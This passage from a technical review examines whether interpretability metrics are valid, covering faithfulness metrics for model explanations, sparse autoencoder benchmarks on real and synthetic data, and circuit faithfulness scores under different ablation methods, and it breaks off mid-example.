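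Chan and colleagues also assume which explanation in each pair is more faithful. They prove that if each pair is in the assumed order with probability above 1 − ε, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε. But they don't measure ε, and only argue that a method that uses the model should beat one that doesn't. One of their attribution methods scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the probability. Comprehensiveness also deletes words and measures the drop in probability, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. This is method variance again, and it favours comprehensiveness, the metric that ranked first.

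A later test also found lower scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) measured the diagnosticity of normalized versions of the two formulas and found averages of 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Its own "soft" versions, which account for each word's importance instead of just deleting or keeping it, reached 0.529 and 0.462. Diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, so a metric's diagnosticity on film reviews is a poor guide to its diagnosticity on other tasks.

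Chan and colleagues suggested testing explanations on a simple model such as linear regression, whose correct explanation can be read from its formula. The alternative is to build a known explanation into a complicated model.

### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) builds such a test for natural-language explanations. For example, a researcher could edit one copy of a language model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No" to the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is then true of the first copy and false of the second, and the reverse holds for the London explanation. For the first copy, a valid faithfulness metric should score the Berlin explanation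 higher than the London one.

This is a much better example of an unfaithful explanation than random numbers, because both explanations are fluent, relevant and about equally absurd to a reader. A metric therefore can't distinguish them by measuring plausibility.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics. Some apply to explanations written after the answer, and others to chain-of-thought reasoning, which the model writes before it answers.

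- Counterfactual edits: insert a random word into the question. The explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word.
- Simulatability: check whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer.
- Early answering: cut off a third of the reasoning.
- Filler tokens: replace the reasoning with dots.
- Adding mistakes: replace a word of the reasoning with its opposite.
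- Paraphrasing: reword the reasoning.
- CC-SHAP: estimate how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and score how well the two sets of contributions match.

The early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes tests give a higher score when the model's confidence changes a lot, on the theory that a large change means the model was relying on the reasoning. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of the reasoning the same, so that test gives a higher score when confidence changes little.

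Of the four tasks, fact checking works like the Paris example. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals, while the other has only the fact that they are cities in those countries. In object counting, a normal model and one that classifies countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture both count two fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. The multi-hop task has 200 questions that need several facts. For example, Genghis Khan has seven children in one copy and eleven in the other, both more than Julius Caesar's three.

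These are the diagnosticity scores for Qwen-2.5-7B (Q) and Gemma-2-9B (G), two small open models:

| Metric | Facts, Q | Facts, G | Analogy, Q | Analogy, G | Counting, Q | Counting, G | Multi-hop, Q | Multi-hop, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 0.560 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |
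| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

No metric was significantly better than chance on every task and model. Paraphrasing did best, with five significant results out of eight, but it averaged only about 0.55. The multi-hop results are weak evidence either way, because with 200 questions a metric has to score about 0.57 to be clearly above chance.

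Simulatability never scored above 0.077, and counterfactual edits scored 0.000 throughout. Ties are again the problem, because both metrics return yes-or-no results and usually return the same result for both explanations. Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no and continuous versions of four metrics. On Qwen's fact checking, the filler tokens metric rose from 0.008 to 0.824 when made continuous, and they conclude that continuous scores are more diagnostic. Continuous scores are certainly more useful for choosing between two explanations, but fewer ties don't show that a metric tracks faithfulness any better.

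Scores far below 0.5 are more informative than scores near it, because pure noise in a continuous metric would give about 0.5. A score of 0.266 means that the metric usually gives the wrong explanation the better score, so it is responding to something other than faithfulness.

The tests on larger models suggest that both metrics may be measuring how steady the model's confidence is when an explanation is altered. On object counting with Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, paraphrasing scored 0.741, 0.847 and 0.936, while filler tokens scored 0.330, 0.195 and 0.084. Each pair adds up to about 1. Paraphrasing gives an explanation a higher score if altering it changes the model's confidence only a little, while filler tokens gives a higher score if the change is large. If the model's confidence is steadier with the faithful explanation, however it is altered, paraphrasing will score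 high and filler tokens will score low.

That could easily happen here, because the main experiments edit the model by stating the new facts in its prompt. Deleting a faithful explanation removes little information because it repeats the prompt's facts, while deleting an unfaithful one may change the answer a lot because it contradicts them. If so, even 0.936 is weak evidence that paraphrasing measures faithfulness.

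### Do the edits change the reasoning?

The labels in this test are correct only if the edited model answers "No" because of Berlin. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. An edited model should have lower perplexity on its own explanation than on the other copy's. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs, fewer of the multi-hop and counting pairs, and less than half of the analogy pairs.

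The analogy results are therefore very hard to interpret. The wording of the explanations is another problem, because one always refers to capitals and the other to cities, and the faithful one always has the same form. A metric that happened to favour one form could score 0.939 on one model and 0.318 on another without detecting faithfulness in either.

Even the success on fact checking is weaker evidence than it seems. A model whose prompt says that Berlin is the capital of France will assign that sentence a high probability when it appears again. It might still answer "No" merely because the prompt contradicts the question. In that case, both copies answer for the same reason, and neither explanation is quite right. A stronger check would be to ask the model other questions that depend on the new fact.

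Changing the weights avoids the repetition. Zaman and Srivastava did this with MEMIT, which finds and alters the parts of the network that store a fact. On fact checking with Qwen, the filler-tokens score fell from 0.824 to 0.459 and the early-answering score from 0.752 to 0.484. They report that scores under the two editing methods correlate at 0.91 on fact checking, 0.90 on analogies and 0.96 on counting, and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But these correlations include simulatability and counterfactual edits, which score near zero under both methods. Without those two, the correlations are −0.37, 0.89 and 0.15. The scores under the two methods correlate well only on analogies, where the edits were least successful. Failed weight edits would also push scores towards 0.5, so the comparison doesn't establish which editing method gives the right scores.

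The two high scores also disappeared when Qwen wrote its own explanations (0.475 for filler tokens and 0.504 for early answering). On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, filler tokens scored 0.299 on fact checking instead of 0.824. The conclusion that these metrics often do no better than chance seems right for the explanations tested, but the experiment can't show how much of the failure is due to the metrics and how much to the edits.

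Some other tests of chain-of-thought metrics add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this can be a misleading proxy, because reasoning may be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint is one known influence on the answer, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete but not necessarily false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two newer designs. In one, experts label reasoning as faithful or unfaithful, and in the other, the model's output shows which intermediate steps must have taken place. The thesis describes both as valuable but still tied to the particular tasks they use.

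### Noise and signal in SAE metrics

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody knows the true features of a language model. Most researchers compare SAEs with SAEBench, a standard suite of tests. Chanin's audit in May 2026 covered six of its evaluations. Automated interpretability, sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL (a causal editing test) are all familiar from the work on random features. The other two are:

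- sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5.
- Spurious correlation removal. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the nurses are women. A probe trained to recognize doctors may then rely on gender. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy the probe regains on balanced data.

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the runs is measurement noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, then the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs evaluated once each is:

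2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The multiplier is 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Score | Mean | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
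| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. Averaging several runs reduces this difference, but by less than the paper states. The paper gives thresholds of roughly 1.6 s for three runs and 1.0 s for five, while its own formula gives about 2.3 s and 1.5 s.

This covers only the noise from evaluating one SAE. Retraining the same design with a different seed gives a different SAE, and researchers usually want to know which design is better. So Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and scored them throughout training. For each of 34 metrics, he calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the variant rather than from the training seed or the point in training at which he measured it. If the scores were pure noise, the variant's share would exceed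 20 percent less than one time in a thousand.

Seven metrics passed that mark. Four of them measure how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activity or how many of its latents are ever active, and do not directly measure whether the latents are meaningful. The other three measure quality: sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. For nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would produce three different winners for about 13.

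The low shares don't necessarily mean the metrics are flawed. If the four variants learned equally good features, even a perfect metric would show no difference between them. Reconstruction error ranked the variants in the same order with every seed, so they do differ in some way, but not necessarily in the quality of their latents. Either way, when a researcher trains each variant only once, the seed mostly determines which one scores best.

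Agreement between metrics also depended on how different the SAEs were. On four SAEs with very different designs or sparsity, the metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. On the four similar variants, the average was 0.08, and the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents had a correlation of −0.4. With only four SAEs to rank, no single correlation is strong evidence. But the averages are consistent with the metrics detecting large differences in quality while noise hides the small differences that most published comparisons involve.

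### Damaged SAEs

Another way to know the right answer is to break an SAE on purpose. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a good SAE, so that each latent was active at the same times as before but had another latent's decoder direction. The shuffled SAE is wrong as an explanation of what the latents do in the model. He also made an SAE with random weights and the same L0.

| Evaluation | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
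|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three evaluations use only the latents' activity, so they missed the shuffled decoder. This is a clear case of construct underrepresentation, since someone who wants to steer or edit a model also needs to know what the latents do. RAVEL and spurious correlation removal easily detected both kinds of damage. Chanin says targeted probe perturbation did too, but that result is much less certain because the original SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

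Gross damage is easy for a metric to detect, but choosing between trained SAEs requires a metric that tracks smaller differences. Only data with known features can show whether a metric does this.

### SAEs with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations with known features without using a language model. They chose 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space and called each one a feature. Each activation is a sum of the features active in it, about 34 on average, each multiplied by a strength. Some features are much more common than others. Many belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

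An SAE trains on these activations without seeing the true features, and two scores then compare its latents with those features. The first score measures what the latents mean. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the closest overall match, and averages the cosine similarity between the paired directions. The second is an F1 score for whether each latent is active exactly when its paired feature is.

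Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on this data, using five designs at seven levels of L0. He then built artificial versions of three SAEBench evaluations. In his version of sparse probing, for instance, the task is to detect whether a particular feature, such as feature 1,347, or a combination of features is active. He included combinations because a human concept may not match a single feature. For example, the model might represent "the letter L" as "capital L or lowercase l". He left out automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real language.

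The table gives the Spearman correlations between the evaluations and the two true scores across the 35 SAEs.

| Evaluation | Latents used or removed | Correlation with matching directions | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
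| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing does best. It tracks whether the latents point in the right directions. In a further check, it had little or no positive correlation with SAE quality when the task concerned features too rare for these SAEs to have learned. But Chanin uses a generous rule, counting a metric as successful if it tracks either true score, and on single features sparse probing tracks only one. Its accuracy on single features also barely distinguishes the SAEs. It was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

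Spurious correlation removal usually removes ten latents, and at that setting its scores correlate quite well with the truth among trained SAEs. But when Chanin tested it on a perfect SAE, whose directions and activity were exactly those of the 4,096 most common features, it ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because the test removes ten latents even though a perfect SAE might need only one or two to represent the unwanted feature, and removing the others can do harm. Removing 500 would do much more harm, which would fit the negative correlation in the table.

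So a metric can rank mediocre SAEs in roughly the right order and still penalize a perfect one. A correlation calculated only from trained SAEs would not reveal this. The problem matters most to researchers trying to build a better SAE than any that exists, since the metric might lead them to discard it.

### Is a sparser SAE more correct?

The 35 SAEs also give mixed evidence for the hope that lowering L0 will push latents towards the true features. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, F1 fell steadily for four of the five designs and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for the fifth, so the latents of sparser SAEs were mostly better at activating at the right times. But the match to the true directions levelled off or improved slightly as L0 rose, so sparser SAEs were no better on that measure and sometimes slightly worse.

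Very low values of L0 are actively harmful, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are two features, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). A quarter of inputs contain only A, a quarter contain only B, and half contain both, so the true L0 is 1.5. Suppose also that an SAE can have only one active latent per input.

| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error with latents A and B | Squared error with latents A and "A plus B" |
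|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The correct latents have four times the error of the wrong ones. If the SAE can use two latents at once, the correct pair has no error, but the wrong pair still has an error of 0.125 because latents can't be negative.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that this happens in training. Their artificial data had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features together, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features under the same limit. They prove that below the true L0, training moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there. With an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong, but many were correct.

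This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and favour the design with the lowest error at each level of sparsity. Both quantities can be measured reliably, but when L0 is too low, an SAE whose latents mix features together scores better than one whose latents match the true features. SynthSAEBench shows that reconstruction error can also be misleading when comparing different designs. "Matching pursuit" SAEs, which select latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones missed, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. The best match came from "Matryoshka" SAEs, in which the first latents must be able to reconstruct the activity without the later ones, even though their reconstruction was poor.

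An SAE can also be too dense to recover the right features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features well. One design recovered all 22 in every run at an L0 of about 4, but only 11 percent of them at an L0 of about 13. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran 200 fits on artificial data, and none recovered the full set of features. The SAEs reconstructed the data nearly perfectly but used about ten times as many latents per input as there were active features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: unless the sparsity constraint is strong enough, infinitely many solutions reconstruct the data well without recovering interpretable features.

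Lowering L0 helps when it is above the true value and hurts when it is below. An SAE with the true L0 can still fail to recover the features. Korznikov and colleagues made data with 3,200 features, 20 of them active at a time, and gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. Three of the four SAE designs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth recovered nearly all the features in the easier version of the data, but in the harder version every design found only the most common features.

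Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes to estimate it from the decoder. Latents that mix the same features will point in similar directions, so one can calculate the average similarity over all pairs of latents:

c = average of |cos(w_i, w_j)|

Here w_i is the direction of latent *i*. In the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0. In two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, c rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at around 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most of them are too sparse.

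The evidence against a very low L0 is more convincing than the evidence for a best value of about 200. In one of the models, c was almost flat over a wide range above 200, and the paper recommends c mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. Sparse probing is also not a neutral measure, because in Chanin's audit it tracked the match to the true directions much more closely than it tracked F1, the score that favoured a lower L0. The best L0 for latents that are active at the right times could therefore be somewhat below 200. Still, two quite different measurements agree that very sparse SAEs do worse, which is a good reason to stop treating a lower L0 as better in itself.

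### How far synthetic results carry over

Artificial data is deliberately easy. Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a single fixed direction, which is the assumption behind SAEs, while real models may represent some concepts in other ways. Even so, the best SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained with the correct labels. The shortcomings of SAEs therefore can't all be explained by real features not being simple directions. Failure on this data is much stronger evidence of a flaw in an SAE design than success is evidence that the design will work on a language model.

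For metrics, the inference is less secure in both directions, because a metric's validity can depend on details of the test data that nobody knows how to set. Chanin repeated his test on three variations of the data, making features rarer, more common or more variable in strength. The correlation between scores on spurious correlation removal and the match to the true directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though these correlations are very imprecise because each variation had only five trained SAEs. Sparse probing results also changed. On the original data, sparse probing scores correlated only weakly with SAE quality when the task concerned features the SAE had no latents for (0.23, with the damaged and perfect SAEs included). This correlation rose to about 0.7 when features were more common or more variable in strength.

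Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their data is realistic because it reproduces patterns already found in language models, such as the good probing results and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. This supports their claim, since the data could have failed to reproduce those patterns. But much of the evidence about SAEs on language models comes from SAEBench scores, including some that the audit found unreliable. The match is most persuasive where it is based on reconstruction error and large probing suites, which are the least noisy measurements. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that real networks may have important properties that nobody has thought to model.

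Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty by testing each metric on many kinds of artificial data and reporting the worst result along with the average. A metric that is accurate whether features are rare or common, independent or related, is more likely to be accurate in a model whose features are unknown. Researchers could also plant a known mechanism in a real network instead of using artificial data, which they have done mainly for circuits.

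## Experiments on faithfulness scores for circuits

Researchers score a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The score depends heavily on how they disable the rest.

### How to score a circuit

A language model can be drawn as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (the blocks that process each word's activity separately), and its edges carry each node's output to later nodes. Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". To score the circuit for this task, a researcher would:

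1. Run the intact model on the prompt and record its output.
2. Run it again, replacing the signal on every edge outside the circuit.
3. Compare the two outputs.
4. Repeat this for many prompts and average the results.

The replacement signals can come from three sources. Resampling uses the signal the same edge carried on another prompt, called the donor, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Mean ablation uses the edge's average signal over many prompts, and zero ablation uses zeros. Resampling and mean ablation preserve information the prompts have in common, such as that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes this shared information too, and can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

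One way to compare the outputs is the KL divergence. If *p* is the intact model's distribution over next words and *q* is the circuit's, then:

KL = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Another option looks only at the two names, using logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

logit difference recovered = 100 × (circuit's logit for "Mary" − circuit's logit for "John") / (the same difference in the intact model)

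If the difference is 4 in the intact model and 3 in the circuit, the circuit recovers 75 percent. A negative result means the circuit favours "John", and a result above 100 percent means it favours "Mary" more strongly than the intact model does.

Both are sufficiency tests. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that they measure how much performance a circuit can support, but not how much the intact model depends on it, because other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. Measuring dependence requires the opposite experiment, which replaces the signals inside the circuit.

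### Different scores for the same circuit

The researchers who found the name circuit reported that it recovers 87 percent of the logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and changed the test. Replacing signals with donor values instead of means lowered the score, and so did replacing them at every word position instead of only at positions not specified in the circuit. Computing the means from more prompts raised the score. Replacing individual edges instead of whole nodes raised it substantially, and some combinations of choices gave scores above 100 percent or below 0. The median was well over 100 percent for edges at specific positions, the test that best matches the claims made about the circuit.

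The score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 percent. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave much higher scores for the name circuit. Scores on single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still behave differently from the model on many prompts.

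Donors can also add information. Another circuit helps the model Pythia-2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model leaves about 33 percent accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling leaves 0 percent, because the donor athlete always plays a different sport and the donor signals push the model towards that sport. Scores from the two procedures therefore start from different baselines. The circuit itself also scored 0 under resampling.

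Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a node if the circuit includes any of them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges in the circuit.

Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit that specifies edges should be tested on edges. Others depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain, as Miller and colleagues showed with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves this information, while zero ablation destroys it. The circuit therefore needs the edge only under zero ablation. An earlier study had run three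 discovery methods with resampling but compared their results with the correct circuit for zero ablation, which none of them fully recovered. In Miller and colleagues' tests, all three methods perfectly recovered the correct circuit for resampling.

The correct circuit therefore depends on the ablation, even when the program is completely known. Shanklin and colleagues' explanation for the disagreement between input-level metrics applies here too, since different ablations test different claims. For the name task, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation does not. But this explanation doesn't cover differences caused by the order of averaging or the number of prompts used to compute a mean, because those choices don't change the claim being tested.

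The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) therefore reports scores from several ablation methods instead of choosing one. But if switching methods changes every circuit's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Testing whether the ranking changes requires several circuits and an independent standard for which is best.

### Models with planted circuits

One possible standard for judging faithfulness scores is a circuit that researchers built into the model. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of a simple program to particular components of the transformer. During training, they replaced a step's value with its value on another input, both in the program and in the assigned components, and penalized the transformer if its output differed from the program's. They also replaced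 the activity of unassigned components with their activity on another input and penalized any change in the output. Without this second penalty, unassigned components ended up contributing to the output.

Resampling and mean ablation confirmed that components outside the planted circuits had little effect, but some of them did matter under zero ablation. The training only discourages these components from *varying* in ways that affect the answer, so the model can still rely on a constant signal from them. Gupta and colleagues say the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but also note the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

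Tests on planted circuits can reveal differences between methods that other comparisons missed. In these tests, ACDC, which goes through edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits found by hand, showed no clear difference between the two. The main limitation of the planted-circuit tests is that each model is very small and performs only one task.

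### Misranking circuits of the same size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings directly, using ten of these models and four tasks in ordinary trained models. The tasks are filling in names, completing a year so that it is later than one mentioned before it (Greater-Than), completing Python function documentation, and forming acronyms.

For each circuit S, they calculated two numbers:

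- F(S), the faithfulness score, is minus the average KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. They calculated it separately under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.
- Q(S), the held-out behaviour, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's answers, including its mistakes. It always uses resampling, with three donors per prompt. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of completions that give a later year.

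Of two circuits, call the one with the higher Q the better circuit, B, and the other the worse circuit, W. Faithfulness misranks the pair if:

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Both circuits in a pair have the same size, so a difference in sparsity can't explain the reversal.

The first experiment used no discovery method. Geng and colleagues made up to 180 variants of each known circuit by swapping between one component and three quarters of them for components outside it. These are the percentages of misranked pairs of variants for the four tasks in ordinary models, with the average loss in Q among misranked pairs in brackets:

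| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1 (2.8 points) | 24.7 (6.3) | 19.5 (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 (1.2) | 6.2 (1.1) | 53.4 (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6 (1.5) | 12.7 (3.6) | 18.6 (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8 (4.0) | 20.2 (15.7) | 33.8 (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, the zero-ablation score was no better at choosing the circuit with the higher Q than random guessing, which would misrank about half of the pairs. On the planted circuits, misranking ranged from 0.7 to 16.3 percent under resampling and reached 70 percent on two tasks under zero ablation. The constant signals that Gupta and colleagues found may explain some of this misranking. But among pairs that included the published name circuit, zero ablation misranked only 3.9 percent, while mean ablation misranked 33.9 percent.

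The second experiment compared circuits from ACDC and three other discovery methods. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge, EAP-IG averages such gradients over several steps, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. Each method ran 30 times per task on different prompts. On the four ordinary tasks, the score under resampling misranked 15.9 percent of pairs from EAP, 24.4 percent from EAP-IG, 20.6 percent from ACDC and 13.2 percent from Edge-SP. Using logit or probability differences instead of KL changed the results little overall. All three scores come from the same runs with the same replacements, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

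### How serious the errors are

A pair counts as misranked even if the two circuits differ only slightly in Q. On most of these tasks, each circuit gives 300 test answers (100 prompts with three donors each), so one answer changes Q by 0.33 points. Under resampling, the median loss among misranked pairs of discovered circuits was 0.67 points, or two answers in 300. A new set of test prompts could easily reverse a difference that small, so some of the 13 to 24 percent is probably due to noise in Q rather than a fault in the faithfulness score.

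Large losses are a better guide. Geng and colleagues' counts for the four ordinary tasks give these percentages of all pairs:

| Circuits | Replacement | Misranked | Misranked with a loss of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Resampling | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Edited | Mean | 15.5 | 5.9 |
| Edited | Zero | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| Discovered | Resampling | 18.0 | 0.7 |
| Discovered | Mean | 27.6 | 2.6 |
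| Discovered | Zero | 41.2 | 9.5 |

Under resampling, choosing a circuit by its score rarely meant choosing a much worse one. The last column understates this risk for circuits that differ a lot, because it includes pairs less than 5 points apart, which cannot produce a 5-point loss. But noise in Q clearly can't explain the results for zero ablation.

### Is the circuit with the higher Q really better?

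The comparison between replacements favours faithfulness scores that use resampling, because they share method variance with Q, which always uses resampling. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q under zero ablation, the zero-ablation score might have done best. The rise from 4.4 to 53.4 percent on Greater-Than shows that a faithfulness score's agreement with Q depends heavily on the replacement. The rise counts against zero ablation only if resampling is closer to how the model normally works.

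That is plausible, but it fits poorly with the study's own explanation for misranking, called context distortion. A circuit's components depend on signals from outside the circuit, and replacing those signals makes the components work under unusual conditions. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because it reflects what the intact model does. Q depends on donor signals, which, according to the study, also cause this problem.

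Q also measures behaviour rather than mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, and this affects their results for the planted circuits. On nine of the ten tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average Q than the planted circuit, and on the tenth they tied. On three tasks, the zero-ablation score ranked the planted circuit above all 85 distinct circuits that EAP-IG found. All 85 comparisons count as misrankings because the planted circuit's Q was 0.6 to 2.2 points lower.

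This doesn't prove that Q was wrong in those cases. To test the planted circuits edge by edge, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of every component in them, which turned 14 edges into 177 on one of the three tasks. A discovered circuit with 177 edges could contain the same 14 plus 163 others that are more useful than the ones they had to keep. But a "misranking" here means a conflict with behaviour under resampling, and the score may sometimes be right about the mechanism when Q is wrong.

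### Restoring the original signals

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits from the discovery experiment that differed in Q by at least 0.5 points and that the score misranked on both the validation and the test prompts. They then replaced some of the substituted signals with those the intact model produces on the same prompt, and checked whether the score ranked the better circuit first. They restored signals in groups, each consisting of the excluded connections into one component. For every pair, they tried ten selections of groups at each of five sizes, from 80 percent of the groups down to 5 percent. A selection counted as a success only if it corrected the ranking on the validation prompts and then on the test prompts.

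At least one selection succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. Restoring 80 percent of the groups worked for 92 pairs, and restoring 5 percent worked for 60. At the 5 percent level, the typical successful selection involved one receiving component and 17 connections.

This is a causal experiment of the kind that Borsboom and colleagues wanted from validation research. The ranking reversed when only the signals outside the circuits changed, which shows that the ranking can depend on a few of those signals.

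The experiment is weaker evidence that restoring signals corrects errors. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. These matter because even if each try had only a 6 percent chance of reversing a ranking, at least one of 50 independent tries would succeed about 95 percent of the time, though the actual tries were not independent. They also did not apply the search to pairs that the score had ranked correctly. If restoring signals reversed most of those rankings too, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, not that the original signals make them more accurate. The results on test prompts don't settle this because they only show that a reversal carries over to new inputs. In at least four of the 96 successes, the reversal also moved a discovered circuit above a planted one.

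### Matching outputs with a different mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of a replacement that matches a layer's outputs by a different mechanism. The replacement is a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and predicts a layer's output from its input. Researchers can trace circuits through the transcoder's latents instead of the original layer.

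The layer in the example computes the absolute value of each number in its input. It can do this with two simple units per number, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Trained on random inputs, the transcoder learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that recognizes *p* and produces the whole answer:

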